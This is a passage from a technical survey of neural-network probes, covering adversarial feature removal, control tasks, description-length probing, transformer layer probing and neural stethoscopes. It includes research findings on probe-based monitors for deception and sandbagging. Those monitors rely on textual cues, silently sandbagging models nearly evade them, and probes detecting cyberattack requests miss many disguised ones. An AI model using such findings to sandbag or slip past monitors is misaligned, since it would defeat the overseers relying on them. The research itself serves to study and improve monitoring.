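Information theory gives a reason to expect that an encoder which defeats its probe has removed the property and not just confused one classifier. Let S be the property, Z the activations, and q(s|z) the probability that the probe gives to the value s. The probe's average loss, its cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

L_s = E[−log q(S|Z)] = H(S|Z) + E[KL(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))]

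The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains when Z is known. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, p(s|z). It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. An unrestricted probe at its optimum gives the true probabilities, so its loss equals H(S|Z).

The mutual information between property and activations is

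I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The encoder cannot change H(S), which depends only on how common each value of the property is. With an optimal probe, every increase in L_s therefore lowers the mutual information by the same amount. If L_s reaches H(S), the mutual information is zero, and no classifier can predict the property better than one that uses only the overall frequencies of its values.

For example, suppose two domains are equally common, so H(S) = log 2, or about 0.693. The layer has one binary unit, which matches the domain 90% of the time. The optimal probe's loss is 0.325, so the unit carries 0.368 nats of information about the domain. If training reduces the match rate to 60%, the loss rises to 0.673 and only 0.020 nats remain.

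*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) and *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) both use this argument to describe where the game should end. The argument depends on two strong assumptions.

One assumption is that the probe is optimal. If it isn't, the encoder can raise L_s by making the probe's probabilities less accurate, without changing H(S|Z). In the example, a probe that answers 50% for every input has a loss of 0.693, the same as for a layer with no information about S, but this layer still carries 0.368 nats. In general, H(S) − L_s is a lower bound on the mutual information between S and Z, so raising L_s lowers the bound but can leave the mutual information unchanged. Checking whether the property has really gone requires a test with a fresh probe.

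The derivation's other assumption is that the probe reaches its optimum after every change to the encoder, whereas in practice it takes only one or a few steps. Louppe and colleagues note that nobody had proved convergence for a limited number of steps. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, later showed that ordinary gradient descent can violate the conditions for convergence in this game, often lowering accuracy on the target domain. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow a differential equation more closely, and improved performance by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations.

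If the property and the main label are related, removing the property from a layer reduces accuracy on the label, even when the encoder and the classifier are both trained optimally. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the lighting in a photograph is independent of who is in it, so an encoder can discard the lighting and keep the identity. But age and income are related, so an encoder that discards age must lose some information about income. Suppose the property and the label are both evenly split and agree 80% of the time. The label alone then carries 0.193 nats of information about the property. Any layer that lets the decoder recover the label perfectly must carry at least that much, and λ controls how much accuracy is given up to get below it.

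### Gender, lighting and particle collisions

Edwards and Storkey used the method for fairness. In the Adult dataset, which has census records of 45,222 people, the main task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the probe's task was to predict gender. In a set of about 100,000 hospital records, the main task was to predict readmission, and the probe's task was to predict whether the patient was Caucasian. They measured success by how much the share of "yes" decisions differed between the two groups.

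The loss of accuracy depended on how much the user cared about this difference. Edwards and Storkey scored each network by its accuracy minus t times the difference, with t between 0 and 3, and tried 100 random settings for their method and for an earlier one that sorts people into clusters. Their method scored higher at every t on the census data, and its advantage was statistically significant for most values. On the hospital data, the advantage was significant up to a t of about 2. Giving the adversarial loss more weight relative to the main loss reduced the difference between the groups, but only up to a point. Equal decisions do not prove that the hidden layer has lost its information about gender, because the output may not use that information.

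They also trained a network to remove text from photographs of faces. Some training photographs had text and others did not, but no photograph appeared in both versions. The adversary checked the network's output for text. The results looked plausible, but zooming in revealed flaws.

Xie and colleagues gave the encoder the value of the property as an extra input, because an encoder can correct for a dark photograph more easily if it receives the lighting as an input. The property must therefore also be known when the network is in use. They tested the method on faces of 38 people lit from five directions, with 190 training images and 1,096 test images. A classifier could identify the lighting with 96% accuracy from the original images and 57% from the trained layer. Accuracy on the main task, identifying the person, was 89%, compared with 78% from the original images and 85% for the best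 earlier method. Suppression helped the main task here, as the theory predicts for an independent property. However, a good deal of information about the lighting probably remained, since guessing would be only 20% accurate if the five directions were equally common in the test images. The 57% would be less telling if one direction dominated them.

On the Adult data, where age was the suppressed property, a logistic regression predicted age from the layer about as well as always guessing the more common age group. The network's accuracy on the main task was 84.4%, compared with 82.3% and 81.3% for two earlier fairness methods. Its overall accuracy was similar to or lower than that of a network with no fairness constraint, but its accuracy on people who did not fit the usual pattern of age and wealth was higher (78.8%, compared with 74.8%).

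In a third experiment, Xie and colleagues suppressed the source language in a system that translates French and German into English. They measured only translation quality, using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. BLEU rose from 35.5 to 36.1 for French and from 27.7 to 28.1 for German. With the same architecture but no adversary, the scores were 35.3 and 27.6, so the improvement did not come from the extra parameters. The adversary had to be a recurrent network, which processes the sentence in order, because simpler ones did not work. This fits the requirement for a strong probe.

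Louppe and colleagues moved the adversary from a hidden layer to the network's output. Their classifier separated two kinds of jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Some come from W bosons, which might indicate a new particle, and the rest from ordinary processes. Other protons often collide at the same moment and add unrelated energy to the jets. This effect, called pileup, varies with running conditions, so physicists want a classifier whose scores do not depend on it. The adversary received only the classifier's score and was trained to predict whether the event had pileup.

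Louppe and colleagues measured success by the expected statistical significance of a discovery, allowing for uncertainty about pileup. Without the adversary, it peaked at about 7. At λ = 10 the peak rose to 7.8, because the benefit of steadier scores outweighed the loss of accuracy. At λ = 500 the classifier lost too much accuracy and the peak fell. *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) credits them with the first proposal of this kind of adversarial approach in the field.

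The mutual-information argument also holds when the adversary reads the output instead of a hidden layer, but it then covers only the output, so the hidden layers may still carry information about pileup. That is harmless for a physicist who uses only the score, but it would matter to anyone who reused the layers for another task. An adversary at the output can also handle continuous properties. In a simpler test, Louppe and colleagues had the adversary predict a probability distribution, as a mixture of five bell curves, instead of choosing between categories.

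### When the probe is too confident

A drawback of plain gradient reversal is that the encoder receives the weakest signal when the property is easiest to read from the layer. If the probe assigns probability σ to the correct answer, the reversed gradient of the logistic loss pushes that answer's logit down with strength 1 − σ, which shrinks toward zero as σ approaches 1.

Two other losses avoid this. With flipped labels, the encoder is trained to lower the probe's loss on the wrong answer, which gives a gradient of σ. With a uniform target, it is trained to bring the probe's prediction to 50%, which gives a gradient of σ − 0.5. The table compares the gradients before they pass back through the probe's weights.

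| Probability given to the correct answer | Plain reversal | Flipped labels | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Label flipping comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warned that the original loss might give the first network too little gradient. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the only reason to flip the labels is to give a network a strong gradient when it is losing. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried the flipped-label loss and saw no significant improvement, possibly because their probes were not confident enough for it to matter. Fuchs and colleagues adopted it for numerical stability.

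Another approach is to keep the probe and the encoder evenly matched. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the probe's update when its accuracy was above, say, 90%, and the encoder's update when it was below about 60%. This sometimes helped. A probe that is too weak is also unhelpful, because its gradient carries little information about the property.

*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) points out that training with flipped labels can oscillate if the activations of both domains are free to change. The encoder can make the probe misclassify by swapping the two domains' activations, but once the probe reverses its answers, the encoder has to swap them again. Tzeng and colleagues avoided this by fixing the source encoder and training a separate target encoder to match it.

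The uniform target removes the reward for making the probe confidently wrong. In the last row of the table, its push is negative, which moves the prediction back towards 50%. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) introduced this loss for domain adaptation under the name "domain confusion".

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) shows why the choice of encoder loss matters more when a property has several values. If the first of three values is correct, a probe that gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 has the same loss as one that gives 0.33 to each, but its prediction still contains information because it favors the third value over the second. Roy and Boddeti therefore trained the encoder to maximize the entropy of the probe's prediction, which is highest when all values are equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend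 on the correct answer, so the encoder can also learn from examples whose sensitive label is unknown, although the probe still needs some labelled ones. Their method did better than the ones they compared it with on most of their tasks.

For a yes-or-no property and an optimal probe, all these losses are lowest when the layer leads the probe to make the same prediction for every input. They differ in how training approaches that point, and a stronger gradient does not guarantee that training reaches it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that, in a very small adversarial game with the flipped-label loss, gradient descent does not converge when both sides update at the same time, even if it starts close to the solution.

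## Zero weight: probes that only read, and what their accuracy means (2016 to 2026)

A probe with a loss weight of zero does not influence the encoder, so there is no game between them that could fail to converge, but its score is hard to interpret. In 2016 Alain and Bengio put linear probes on the layers of several image networks and blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the networks. Over the following decade, other researchers found several ways a probe can score well for the wrong reason.

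### A probe on every layer

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers, after it had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A whole layer holds too many numbers for a probe, so they pooled each channel, which is one filtered version of the image, into a single number. The table shows how often the probes chose the wrong category on held-out images.

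| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The error fell at every block but one, where it rose from 76% to 77%. Some of the improvement may come from width, since the later probes received more numbers. But the error also fell by 26 percentage points from block 8 to block 13, where the width stayed the same.

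Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it. Its random layers already reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A low error in a trained layer is therefore weak evidence of learning unless someone compares it with the error in the same layer before training.

Their most practical result came from a network that they deliberately made too deep to train normally. It had 128 layers of 128 units each, far more than recognizing digits requires. When they added a skip connection, a direct path around the first half of the network, training succeeded. The problem was not visible in the loss, but the probes showed that the skip connection had left the first 64 layers unused. Those layers carried no useful signal, although their weights were not zero.

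In the same year, Piotr Mirowski and colleagues probed an agent that was learning to find its way through mazes. Their probe predicted the agent's position from its hidden layer. They blocked the probe's gradient, so any information the layer held about position came from learning to navigate.

### How a layer can lose information and become easier to read

No layer can add information about the input, yet the probes in ResNet-50 improved with depth. The earlier example of two units, each +1 or −1 with all four combinations equally common, shows how both can be true. A linear probe cannot read whether the two agree. Now suppose the next layer computes two new units:

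a = max(0, z₁ + z₂)

b = max(0, −z₁ − z₂)

If both inputs are +1, the new layer holds (2, 0), and if both are −1, it holds (0, 2). If they disagree, it holds (0, 0). A linear probe can now get every case right by checking whether a + b is greater than 1. The first layer carried 2 bits of information, enough to identify which of the four inputs occurred, but the new layer carries only 1.5 bits because it no longer distinguishes the two cases of disagreement.

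An image classifier's output layer is linear, so training favors activations just before it that are linearly separable by class. The loss does not require separability to improve steadily through the earlier layers. Alain and Bengio were surprised that it improved so regularly, and described this as a by-product of ordinary training.

### Control tasks

Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit, since large networks can fit even random labels. Belinkov's 2022 review adds that scores are hard to compare between tasks and that researchers find only the properties they thought to test.

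Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for a verb, it was a verb in every sentence. These tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

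selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
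| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorize so many random tags could also have memorized real ones. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout did not.

The large probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe combined two separate clues, that the word was a name and that it ended in "s".

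Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, almost the same as the second layer, with a selectivity of only 20.6. The selectivity scores suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words, so its similar accuracy may not mean that the second layer learned almost nothing about grammar.

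A high control score shows that a probe could have memorized the real tags, but not that it did. The score also depends on the layer more than the control method assumes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. One reason for such results is that a random tag depends only on the word, which the layer usually encodes, so some of the information needed for the control task comes from the layer.

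### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by using the probe to compress the labels. The score is the number of bits that Alice, who has the activations and labels, must send for Bob, who has only the activations, to recover every label. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

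Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the score has to include the cost of conveying it. In the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train identical probes on that block and use them to compress the next one, and they retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the first block has t₁ labels with K possible values, the total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations),

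where the sum covers all later labels and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

Suppose we have 800 yes-or-no labels and two layers, A and B. Probes trained on all 800 labels reach 95% accuracy on new data for both layers, but the probe for A learns faster.

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits for layer A | Bits for layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none | 100 | 100 |
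| 101 to 200 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 40 | 140 |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | | 250 | 490 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 800 bits. Both layers allow some compression, but B takes almost twice as many bits as A because its probe needs more examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, and the method removes units that take more bits than they save. Both codes gave similar results. The table compares accuracy with the online code for ELMo, using the data from Hewitt and Liang's experiments and a probe with two hidden layers.

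| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had shorter codes in all ten. Code length also varied less between training runs. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

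Selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure, was higher for layer 2, so the two improvements on accuracy give different answers about which layer represents parts of speech better. This is probably because a word's identity is a useful clue to its tag. Selectivity penalizes a layer that makes individual words easy to recognize, but code length does not, so a layer can have a short code partly because it identifies words well.

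### The dispute over powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a property and a layer's activations. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on this quantity, so to measure how much information a layer holds, we should use the most accurate probe we can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the layer encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. On this view, the two are not alternatives, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the layer.

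Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalizing memorization, because learning a language involves a lot of it. The best possible method for the control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag, and they doubted that such an artificial task could show which probe to use for real language.

A language model such as BERT almost never gives two different sentences the same activations, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under their definition, a perfect probe's result would depend only on the language and would reveal nothing about BERT.

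To get a more useful number, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a baseline that ignores context. If c(Z) is the baseline's version of the activations Z, the gain for a property S is

G = H(S | c(Z)) − H(S | Z),

or the amount by which the context in Z reduces the remaining uncertainty about S. Their stronger baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain was about 12%, in English.

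In Turkish, BERT's estimated gain over fastText for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because fastText's vector depends only on the word, and BERT's activations in principle identify the word. The estimate was negative because even the best of 50 trained probes could not learn to extract all the information from limited data. In practice, a powerful probe therefore also measures how easy the information is to learn. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

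Description length is one such definition. A theory of usable information, also from 2020, counts only the information that a limited family of probes can extract. In the same year, Pimentel and other colleagues proposed "Pareto probing", which reports the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) cites all three. The LessWrong post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* defends the older preference, arguing that success with a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the network and stronger evidence about the probe.

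The right probe depends on the question. A simple probe is better for testing whether a network has made a property easy for its later layers to use, since those layers can do only limited computation. Checking that a layer no longer reveals a patient's sex requires the strongest probe available, because an attacker would also try nonlinear ones.

### Information the task never needed

A better measure of what a layer encodes still does not show whether the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues tested this by making a property useless for the main task. Their networks classified whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For one experiment, the researchers kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training examples. Because tense never varied, it could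 not help with the classification.

They then tested how well a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences. The probe reached 82.79% accuracy on a network trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.93% on the same type of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. They repeated this with four network types and three properties, including whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The relevant words in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set, so it could not have memorized them.

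Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier training task had produced. With random initial vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 82.48% to 61.4% for the same type of network. A probe on a network trained in several stages may therefore detect information from an earlier stage.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues measured reliance directly by removing properties from the activations of BERT, whose main task is to predict words. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* describes it, the method involves four tests:

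1. A probe must be able to read the property from the layer.
2. Removing the property must make word prediction worse.
3. The loss must be greater than the loss from removing the same amount of random information.
4. Giving the property back to the network must restore most of its performance.

The third test matters because some properties occupy more of a layer than others. A property with dozens of values may take many deletions to remove, and that many deletions could harm the network even if it did not use the property. The fourth test checks that the harm came from losing the property rather than from other damage.

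Elazar and colleagues found that BERT did not necessarily use the properties with high probe scores to predict words. They used the older deletion procedure, which later proved less precise than mean projection and LEACE.

### Which part of a transformer to read

Alain and Bengio found that accuracy rose with depth in networks trained on the same labels as the probes. Most large models now train on general data, and researchers probe them for many other tasks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and 9 language models. They probed eight places inside each transformer block instead of only its output, which researchers call the residual stream.

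The language model accuracies are averages over 24 text classification tasks. Probes on the final output were never the best. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy was 57.6% at the final output and 58.3% at the output of the block 60% of the way through the model. Probing that block just after its second normalization step, which rescales the activations before they enter the feedforward part, gave 61.1%. The best position in the model gave 61.6%. Across the nine models, the position after normalization at 60% depth beat the final output by an average of 2.44 points.

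Results for the vision models were less regular. The best place to probe was usually inside the feedforward part of a block, and the improvement over the final output reached 10 points on some datasets. Those positions generally have more activations than the output, so a wider probe may explain part of the gain. Width cannot explain the gains in language models, because normalization leaves the number of activations unchanged. It mainly rescales them, which suggests that it makes information easier to read rather than adding more.

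Odonnat and colleagues used the test results to choose each best position, so the maximum gains are upper limits on what a user could expect. They also found that the middle layers gave the best probes when a vision model's original training data differed greatly from the new task, but after further training on that task, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layer. Alain and Bengio's finding that accuracy rises with depth therefore still holds for a network trained on the task being probed, but not in general.

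### Predicting the activations from the property

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much of a layer's variation a property accounts for. In a layer with 100 units that vary equally, one unit might encode the speaker of a recording while the other 99 respond to speech sounds. A probe could identify the speaker without error, although that unit accounts for only 1% of the layer's variation.

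Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It is a linear regression that predicts the activations from known properties of the input, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the grammar. They measure the share of the activations' variation that the regression fails to explain:

unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

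They then leave out one property, refit the regression and see how much this share rises. The increase measures what the property contributes beyond the others. If grammatical category were readable only because each word usually belongs to one category, leaving it out would barely raise the share as long as the regression still had the words.

In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes at their best layers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet leaving out the speech sounds harmed the reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker. The contrast was sharper in a version trained further to recognize speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds fairly well, but they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, and without the speaker the regression explained almost none of the variation.

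Shen and colleagues also tested whether models encode grammar separately from words. In BERT and wav2vec2, leaving out grammatical properties increased the unexplained variance even when the regression still had the word vectors. The words contributed more than the grammar. These rankings depend on how much detail the experimenter uses to describe each property, and the regression can miss non-linear relationships. A large contribution also doesn't prove that the model relies on that property.

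### Probes that follow the wording

Many recent probes are built to detect something a language model is doing, such as deceiving its user, rather than a grammatical property. Researchers usually report these probes' performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of positive cases a probe catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

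Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

A probe can achieve a high AUROC by reacting to words that reveal the answer. For example, a probe for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) may detect the instructions to underperform rather than the sandbagging itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behavior away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

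The researchers also trained models to show a behavior without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for bias was 0.58, against 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, almost no better than chance, against 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. These comparisons use different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the text as well as the filtering does. But a monitor would be most useful for catching silent sandbagging, since anyone can read an open admission without a probe.

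*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports a larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed the most predictive words. This supports the conclusion that the probes depended on vocabulary, but losing information alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5. These probes ranked harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time, so reversing their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The remaining text must still have differed systematically between the two groups.

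A probe can also detect a prompt's format instead of the property it is meant to measure. Several studies had used probes to argue that language models internally represent whether they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and did not generalize to free-form prompts.

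Control tasks can detect such shortcuts if the experimenter knows which one to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. For one control, the experimenters shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, which preserved only the labels' link with position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

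### Long inputs

Google uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones, some of which were around a million tokens long.

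The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a malicious request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 2, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would give 5 in both cases, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens could cause a false alarm.

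Kramár and colleagues observed both problems. The table shows how often several probes missed attacks and how often they flagged harmless long prompts. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in its average. The rolling version computes this average over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
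|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but required 22 times the resources. The rolling attention probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

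Unlike AUROC, these error rates depend on the alarm threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold using short prompts. They weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because very few real users are attackers. If a probe's scores shift with prompt length, it can fail at such a threshold even if it still ranks long attacks above long harmless prompts.

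Disguised requests were still difficult to detect. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, missed 21% when asked to classify the same prompts. The cheapest effective arrangement combined the two. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to the language model, and the overall error was lower than with either alone.

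## One setting for all three regimes: neural stethoscopes (2018 to 2019)

Before 2018, researchers mostly studied three subjects separately: reading a hidden layer, adding outputs that help training, and training an encoder against an adversary. *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019) combined them into one method controlled by a single setting, the loss weight λ. The 2019 paper is the final version of the 2018 paper that named the three regimes. The "stethoscope" is the probe.

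Most of the methods already existed, as Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged. Their experiments were new in that they used one network throughout and, for one property, tested λ at zero, above zero and below zero. A stethoscope also needs the value of the suppressed property only as a training label, so the value doesn't have to be known when the network is in use, whereas Xie and colleagues' adversarial training requires it as an input to the network.

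### Comparing layers of different sizes

Alain and Bengio's probes on deeper layers received more input values than those on earlier layers, so width may explain part of the improvement they saw with depth. For a fairer comparison, Fuchs and colleagues require the probe to have the same capacity at every layer and access to each unit separately, which rules out pooling units beforehand.

Their probe is a two-layer perceptron, with one hidden layer that replaces negative sums with zero. To meet both conditions, they place a sparse matrix M between the layer's activations x and the probe's input x′:

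x′ = M·x + b

Most entries of M are zero, and training adjusts the rest. Every probed layer has the same number of trainable entries, which is at least the number of units in the largest probed layer. Each column has at least one trainable entry, so every unit reaches the probe. Each row has the same number of trainable entries, so every element of x′ combines the same number of inputs.

For example, suppose we compare a layer of 12 units with a layer of 6, and x′ has four elements. Connecting every unit to every element would take 48 weights for the larger layer and 24 for the smaller. If each layer gets 12 trainable entries instead, each element of x′ combines three inputs. Each unit in the larger layer then feeds only one element of x′, while units in the smaller layer feed two on average. This keeps a wider layer from getting a larger probe, but it may make a property harder to read from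 that layer if the property depends on particular combinations of units.

When λ is not zero, Fuchs and colleagues don't need to compare layers, so they fully connect the probe to the last layer before the logits. The decoder is then only the network's output layer, and the probe's gradient reaches every earlier layer.

### The loss for a negative weight

For a negative λ, Fuchs and colleagues train the encoder on a different loss from the one in the general definition:

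L_y + |λ| · L_s̄

Here L_s̄ is the probe's loss with the labels flipped, so the encoder learns to make the probe give the wrong answer. As in other uses of flipped labels, this is meant to keep the gradient strong when the probe is confident and correct.

The positive and negative halves of the λ scale therefore do not match exactly. Flipped labels and a plain reversed gradient produce gradients of equal size only when the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* also explains that the game is no longer zero-sum once the labels are flipped, and that no single value function describes it.

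### Towers that look as if they should fall

The test case was a network that predicts from a picture whether a stack of blocks will fall. *ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) had introduced 20,000 simulated stacks for this task and compared two image networks. After training on stacks of varied shapes, Inception-v4 classified 84.9% of the simulated test images correctly, against 58.8% for the older AlexNet. Fuchs and colleagues therefore used Inception-v4.

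Groth and colleagues had also blurred small patches of each picture to see which ones affected the prediction. In 80% of cases, the patches that did were around the point where the stack failed. This is encouraging, but it does not show what rule the network applies there, and that rule could still rely on a misleading cue.

A single column of blocks stands if, at every contact between two blocks, the combined center of mass of all the blocks above lies over the contact area. Fuchs and colleagues call such a tower globally stable. They call a tower locally stable if each block would stay on the one below with nothing on top of it. Local stability is easier to judge by eye, but it does not determine whether the tower stands.

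Suppose a tower has three equal blocks, each 20 cm wide, and we measure positions from the center of the bottom block, so its edge is at 10 cm. If the middle block is centered at 12 cm, it would fall without the top block. But if the top block is centered at 4 cm, the two upper blocks have a combined center of mass at 8 cm, and the tower stands. If the middle block is instead at 7 cm and the top one at 14 cm, each block's center is above the block below it, but the combined center of mass is at 10.5 cm, so the tower falls.

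Fuchs and colleagues generated 1,000 towers of each possible kind:

| Kind of tower | Locally | Globally | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stable | stable | stable | easy |
| Leaning | stable | unstable | hard |
| Counterbalanced | unstable | stable | hard |
| Plainly unstable | unstable | unstable | easy |

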